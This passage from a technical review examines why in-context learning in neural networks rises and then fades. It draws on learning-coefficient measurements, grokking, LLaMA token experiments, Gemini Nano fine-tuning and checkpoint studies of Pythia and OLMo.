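The comparison of trained networks doesn't show whether complexity rose during the switch. To find out, a researcher needs to measure the LLC at many checkpoints of one run. The researcher also needs a baseline, because the LLC can change for reasons unrelated to memorization.

Hoogland and colleagues provide the baseline. Their regression network had about 50,000 weights. It saw a new task in every sequence, so it had no fixed set of tasks to memorize, but the LLC still rose and fell.

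| Training steps | LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | Rises | The network learns to predict zero whatever the context |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | Rises | It learns to use the context |
| 40,000 to 320,000 | Falls | It improves on typical inputs and gets worse on unusually large ones; many normalization weights go to zero |

The pattern recurred across five seeds. Hoogland and colleagues think the loss of normalization weights partly explains the fall, since the output no longer depends on many of the other weights. The theory they draw on mainly describes rises in the LLC, and they regard explaining these falls fully as an open problem. In a two-layer language model, the LLC also fell during one of the stages when an induction circuit was forming.

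Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries where the smoothed LLC curve levels off, so the number of stages depends on how much they smooth the curve and how far apart the checkpoints are. Still, the boundaries coincided with changes in behaviour that they measured separately. In the regression network, two standard curvature measures were less informative because they sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the LLC and missed three of the four boundaries.

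Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout their training runs and compared each curve with the one from the network trained on unlimited tasks. For some of the smaller values of K that produced transience, the LLC spiked at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest. They interpret this as a move from a simple, ridge-like solution to a more complex, memorizing one. The spike is the most direct evidence that complexity rises when a network switches solutions.

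At larger K, the spike was weak or absent, although the LLC stayed above the baseline. The switch came close to or during a decline in the LLC in every network, probably because of the same loss of normalization weights that Hoogland and colleagues saw. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this decline hides any rise caused by memorization, but there may have been no rise. To find out, they would have to repeat the measurement while preventing the decline, for example by fixing the normalization weights.

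The decline might also explain why networks trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Transience stopped at roughly the number of tasks where the switch to memorization would have overlapped with the decline. If the collapsing weights make further change difficult, the network may have lost its ability to memorize before memorization became worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues present this explanation as preliminary.

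The rising learning rate is another possible confound. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC, even when the training loss was close to zero. An LLC curve recorded while the learning rate rises may therefore partly reflect the schedule. A constant learning rate would avoid this.

### A falling LLC in grokking

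In grokking, the order is reversed, so the LLC should fall when the network switches. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied this in two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime p and whose activation function squares its input. They derive the LLC exactly for networks of this kind, under some technical assumptions. If the network isn't too wide,

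Λ = H(3p − 1)/2

where H is the number of hidden units. Each unit has 3p weights, but one direction doesn't count, because doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the result unchanged.

For p = 23 and H = 100, the formula gives an LLC of 3,400. Cullen and colleagues caution that this is a reference value for typical solutions, and that special solutions can have lower LLCs. For example, a special solution that uses only 40 distinct units would have an LLC of 1,360, so a network can become simpler without losing any weights.

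Some researchers describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high local learning coefficient (LLC) to a generalizing one with a low LLC, and report that the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalization. They use the LLC only to determine which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer. They attribute the timing of the move to the optimizer because the dataset is fixed. The number of samples n doesn't grow, so the Bayesian trade-off between fit and complexity can't shift during training.

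In the regression experiments, the network sees fresh sequences at every step, so n does grow with training time. This makes it more natural to treat training as Bayesian updating, but the comparison is still an analogy. Carroll and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues had earlier found transitions consistent with Bayesian inference in small autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild their inputs. That finding supports the analogy in small networks but does not establish it for transformers.

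Weight decay complicates the grokking result. Cullen and colleagues analyse a training objective that penalizes the weights of both layers, so the LLC could fall along with the weight norm.

### Complexity from compressed programs

Wurgaft and colleagues measure each predictor's complexity as the smallest compressed size of its code and data. This measure doesn't need a trained network, so it can be used even at values of K where no network ever memorizes and the LLC is unavailable.

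The raw file size doesn't depend on the network's behaviour, but the exponent q applied to it does, because q comes from fitting the formula to the network's outputs. Suppose each regression task takes eight 32-bit numbers and the table of tasks doesn't compress. The table below gives the penalty for memorizing, leaving out the much shorter code and a constant factor.

| Number of tasks, K | Size of the table in bits | Penalty with q = 0.7 | Penalty with q = 0.5 | Penalty with q = 0.3 |
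|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | 338 | 64 | 12 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 2,353 | 256 | 28 |
| 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 64 |

From the first row to the last, the penalty grows about 49-fold with q = 0.7 and about fivefold with q = 0.3. The exponent determines both how large the penalty is and how fast it grows with K. Using one value of q for all the runs in a setting limits the freedom to choose it, but the penalty is still partly fitted to the behaviour it should explain.

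Program length also ignores the architecture, so any effect of MLP width shows up in q. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that program length is linked to a transformer's complexity, and call this assumption a crucial limitation. They suggest replacing program length with the number of effective parameters a solution uses, which is close to what the LLC measures.

A researcher could try this by replacing the fitted penalty in their formula with measured LLCs, which would remove q. But the two measures imply different relationships between complexity and K. From K = 32 to K = 128, the table of tasks becomes four times as long, while the LLC that Carroll and colleagues measured hardly changed. Either at least one measure is inaccurate about how much harder memorization becomes, or they measure different things.

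### What an LLC curve can discriminate

The LLC measures the complexity of a network's solution but doesn't show why the network reached it. If memorizing needs more effective parameters, the LLC will rise when the network switches to memorization, whether memorization was slow to learn, had to displace another circuit, or became worthwhile only after enough data. A rise therefore supports the claim that memorization is more complex. The Bayesian account depends on that claim, but rival accounts are also consistent with it.

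A switch without a rise would be more informative. The kernel machines of Turnbull and Simon come close. Their features are fixed, so the squared error is exactly quadratic in the coefficients that combine them. With finitely many features, every minimum has the same LLC, equal to half the number of independent directions the features provide, and the ridge-like phase isn't a minimum. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, which matched their experiments over the range they could test, these machines still generalize before they memorize. Transience can therefore occur without a second solution with a lower LLC, although a Bayesian account that measures complexity by weight norm could still apply.

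Experiments on transformers should measure the weight norm along with the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues plotted both, but in runs without a switch to memorization. The table shows how different combinations of results would bear on the accounts, assuming that the loss falls and the estimates are reliable.

| Change from the generalizing to the memorizing phase | Norm pressure | Kinetic or capacity competition | Bayesian, with the LLC as complexity |
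|---|---|---|---|
| LLC rises, norm rises | Counts against it | Compatible | Compatible |
| LLC rises, norm falls | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| LLC stays level or falls | Depends on the norm | Compatible | Counts against it |

When the LLC estimate and the norm both rise, the larger norm may have caused the rise in the estimate, as in the example of the slowly rising loss. Repeating the estimate with longer chains and several values of B would help detect this. An increase that disappears with longer chains probably came from the sampler.

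The kinetic account is compatible with every row, so testing it requires measuring speed. One could train the memorizing solution separately and record how long it takes to form for each K. If the crossover time followed that duration while the LLC stayed level, as the LLC did between K = 32 and K = 128, this would favour the kinetic account.

A stronger test would be to slow learning directly by scaling down the gradient of the weights that memorize in a regression network, starting only after the ridge-like solution has formed. Gibson and colleagues did this with one part of their Markov-chain network. Scaling the gradient leaves the loss and the theoretical LLC of both solutions unchanged, so the free-energy formula predicts the same crossover time, while the kinetic account predicts a later one. If the crossover came later, the Bayesian account could explain the result only by counting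 learning speed as part of the prior, and the LLC would then no longer be its measure of complexity.

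## Tests on language data and language models

The experiments so far all use tasks designed by researchers, and most use small networks. Others come closer to language by giving a small network word vectors from a language model, fine-tuning a language model, or testing checkpoints saved while a language model was learning from text. Of those described here, only the experiment with word vectors shows ICL rising and then fading as it does on Omniglot.

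### Word vectors from LLaMA

Singh and colleagues repeated their 2023 experiment with words and word fragments (tokens) instead of drawings. They took the input embeddings of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. After removing tokens for single bytes and many non-English characters, they grouped the rest by similarity and kept 3,200 groups. They treated the five tokens furthest from each group's centre as one class with a fixed label. One group contained Britain, England, Madrid and Spanish, and another contained variants of "flag".

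The eight datasets came from four sizes of LLaMA, with two token groupings for each. In-context learning (ICL) faded on all eight, and it was harder to obtain than with images. It never emerged from one set of starting weights, and it was weak with 1,600 classes of ten tokens.

ICL peaked lower and faded sooner than on Omniglot. Singh and colleagues link this to the smaller dataset, which has 16,000 pairs instead of 32,000. But their own Omniglot runs suggest that having twice as many classes, with fewer examples in each, should have made the decline gentler. The faster fading is more likely due to the fixed inputs. A token's vector is the same at every step, whereas the image encoder keeps changing while the network learns to memorize the encoder's outputs. When Singh and colleagues froze a pretrained image encoder and kept the usual 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, ICL also faded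 within a short run.

The experiment shows that transience doesn't depend on images. It is weaker evidence about language, because each sequence still has eight pairs and a query, all classes are equally common and the labels are arbitrary. Singh and colleagues don't report varying weight decay or width on these inputs, so the result doesn't favour any of the four accounts.

### Fine-tuning Gemini Nano

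Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights, by training it further on a small new dataset so that it would memorize where eight people live. Four of the people and their cities had real names, and the other four had invented ones. One prompt was "Where does Kaitlyn live? Only give the name of the city." and its answer was Kingston. After fine-tuning, the model gave the right city for all four people with real names and two of the four with invented names. Before fine-tuning, it got none right.

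To measure ICL, they put a contradicting sentence before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg". As in the flip test, the answer in the context then conflicts with the answer stored in the weights. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times, with a probability above 99.9%. The table shows the fine-tuned model's answers, with the reported log-probabilities converted to percentages.

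| Person | City memorized in fine-tuning? | Answer when the context names Kjheergg | Probability of Kjheergg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cxx1h | Yes | Kxxh | 16% |
| Vzbiik | No | Kjheergg | 74% |
| Mmojkr | No | Kjheergg | 96% |
| Trrrrqe | Yes | Memorized city | Almost 0% |
| Benjamin | Yes | Kjheergg | 96% |
| Liz | Yes | Kjheergg | 93% |
| Kaitlyn | Yes | Memorized city | 8% |
| Wiesa | Yes | Kjee | 22% |

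The average probability of the city in the context fell from nearly 100% to about 51%. Of the four failures, two were recalled cities and two were garbled copies, so fine-tuning may also have damaged the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar string. When the context named Toronto instead, the answers almost always followed the context. The memorized answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding a sentence about the weather sharply lowered their probability.

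The experiment shows that memorizing a fact can make a model ignore a context that contradicts it. This is a narrower claim than Chan and colleagues' conclusion that ICL can be transient in real language models. The fine-tuning prompts never contained the answer, so ICL couldn't lower the loss, unlike in the same paper's noise experiment. All four accounts predict memorization when only memorization lowers the loss. A closer match to the Omniglot task would state each person's usual city in the prompt and continue training long after the model answers correctly. Testing the model on people who never appeared in the fine-tuning data would also show whether it has lost a general ability or only changed its answers about the eight people in that data.

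Ordinary instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can have a similar effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few instructions in three common datasets depend on context, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. Adding indicators of context dependence to the training data improved performance on tasks that require context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models on real language tasks with examples in the prompt and varied how closely those examples resembled the target. It found that contrast among the examples separates in-context learning from indiscriminate copying of labels. Both studies show that the composition of the data affects how a language model uses context, but neither shows in-context learning fading while the data stay the same.

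### Recognizing a task and learning one

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers can use these checkpoints to track an ability over time, but they can't change the training conditions.

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested open models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on 16 classification datasets. It distinguished task recognition from task learning, following *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023). In task recognition, a model works out from the examples which task is required and then uses knowledge from pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new link between inputs and labels from the examples.

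To measure task recognition, Wang and colleagues gave the examples random labels, so that only prior knowledge could help. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with unrelated symbols. The first test resembles the CIWL test, and the second resembles the ICL test. The researchers compared 16 checkpoints and the final model, and counted competition whenever one accuracy rose and the other fell between neighbouring checkpoints, each by more than one percentage point.

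The share of intervals with competition depended heavily on how many checkpoints they used:

| Model | 8 checkpoints | 16 checkpoints | 32 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.5% | 37.5% | 53.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 50% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| MiniCPM-2B | 62.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% |

If two accuracies fluctuated independently, they would move in opposite directions about half the time, and slightly less often after the one-point threshold is applied. Most of these figures are at or below that level, so competition in every cell may not be the sign of robustness that Wang and colleagues take it to be. A useful control would pair the changes in one ability with changes in the other from a different part of training. If the share of opposite moves stayed the same, the measure wouldn't be detecting competition.

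Wang and colleagues' comparison of model sizes bears more directly on the capacity-competition account. Among the Pythia models, which share a training setup, competition started earlier in larger models but was generally less intense. They suggest that a larger model can give each ability more neurons of its own. But larger models also learn faster, and their accuracy may simply fluctuate less. The comparisons of dataset size and data order are weaker because they use models from different developers, and those models differ in many other ways.

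These results show no lasting loss of ability. With correct labels, accuracy was best at the end of pretraining, although task recognition and task learning usually peaked at different checkpoints. Wang and colleagues combined the predictions of Pythia-1B's best checkpoint for each ability and reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary model and 52.7% for a combination of two randomly chosen checkpoints. Choosing the best checkpoints therefore added only 3.6 points, which limits how much ability the model could have lost since its peaks.

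### Induction heads that change role

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tracked individual attention heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models and gave each head two scores. The induction score is the share of attention that the head gives to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, measured on repeated random sequences. The function-vector score measures whether the head carries a compact description of the task. To compute it, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples of the task, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

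Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the opposite direction. In the finished models, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that weren't also among the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

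This resembles transience inside a head, but the models' ability to learn from examples kept improving throughout training. The function-vector mechanism only partly replaced induction. Average scores for the strongest induction heads levelled off or fell slightly, and in the larger models these heads still contributed more than function-vector heads to the drop in loss later in a long text.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Learning induction may help the model learn the more effective mechanism, or a head may perform both functions, so that its induction score falls as it divides its attention among more uses. They lean towards the first but note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. In Singh and colleagues' similar experiment on Omniglot, CIWL formed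 without ICL, so the earlier mechanism may not be necessary here either.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested nine checkpoints and the final release of OLMo-2-7B on prompts that state facts about several people. After 17 billion training tokens, the model chose the right fact 24.9% of the time, which is chance level for four options. But its internal vectors were already partly organized by the order in which the prompt mentioned the people. A network can build part of a solution before its answers improve, as the two-layer Omniglot network did.

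*From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests whether a model copies an example or combines rules, which ordinary accuracy tests may not distinguish. Its prompts give separate rules to combine, along with a similar example whose ending conflicts with the combined rule, so copying and combining lead to different answers. The same kind of test could be run on many existing model checkpoints, such as the 27 from Pythia and 21 from the first stage of OLMo 3 used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

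### Changing how larger models train

Checkpoints from finished runs can't show what would have happened with a different weight decay strength (λ). Singh and colleagues cite a relevant large-scale result from Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that optimizers with weight decay produced better language models, but only late in training. Singh and colleagues suggest that weight decay might help at the point where in-context learning would otherwise fade. This is a guess, since better overall performance could come from many other changes.

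*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the length of the training context in a controlled pretraining experiment on synthetic tasks. It compared the models' accuracy when the examples in the prompt supported a rule with their accuracy when the examples contradicted it. For operations on bits and strings, the gap between the two grew steadily with context length, as the models relied more on the examples and less on a stored rule. The gap did not change for arithmetic modulo 10, and it changed for a letter-shifting cipher only at the longest length.

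Nguyen and Reddy found the opposite, that ICL took longer to form in longer contexts. The tasks may explain the difference. In their task, extra items make the one useful item harder to find, whereas extra examples of a rule make it easier to infer. The average gradient was smaller with longer contexts only in the tasks where reliance on context grew. The study interprets this as an easier path for training, which is closest to the kinetic account. But context length also changes how much loss each solution leaves, so the Bayesian account could predict the same shift.

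### Why natural text makes the accounts harder to separate

Some words and facts appear far more often than others in natural text, so each can have its own crossover time. Suppose a million facts appear with frequency proportional to 1/rank, and the model switches from context to memory after seeing a fact 1,000 times. After a billion appearances, it has switched for about 7% of the facts, but those facts make up about 81% of the appearances. After ten billion, it has switched for about 69% of the facts. A score averaged over all the facts would decline slowly even if every switch were sudden, and the shape of the decline would mostly reflect word frequencies, whichever account is correct.

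Pretraining also repeats the same text few times. Each Omniglot drawing recurs throughout a long run, but a rare fact may appear only a few times in a language model's training data. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Chang and colleagues found that each exposure to a fact raises its probability slightly, and that the model gradually forgets the fact unless it sees it again. Memorization can therefore weaken between appearances, which the simple formulas for crossover time leave out.

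Developers may also change the data partway through pretraining. CrystalCoder-7B was trained again on some of its code data in its last stage, and Wang and colleagues observed more competition in that stage, which they suggest the repetition caused. However, the last stage also concentrated on Python and web code, so the change of subject could have had the same effect. If an ability drops after such a change, the reason may be that it is less useful for predicting the new data.

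Natural text is also hard to test on because nobody knows the best predictor for it. Text has no natural count of tasks K, and researchers can't write down a generalizing or a memorizing predictor, so they can't calculate the loss gap as they can in regression. Chan and colleagues point out that context helps in some passages but not in others, such as the start of a document, where there is no useful context yet. Memory has the advantage there, but elsewhere the better strategy can vary from one word to the next.

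Whether copying the answer from the context works better than recalling the usual answer can depend on how errors in the text are related. Chan and colleagues consider a question with two possible answers, where each statement of the answer is wrong with probability p. Recall fails with probability p whether or not the errors are related. Copying is perfect if the context and the target always contain the same error, but if the errors are independent, it fails whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With independent errors and p = 0.1, copying is wrong 18% of the time and recall 10%. To predict which solution should last, a researcher would therefore have to know how common repeated and independent errors are.
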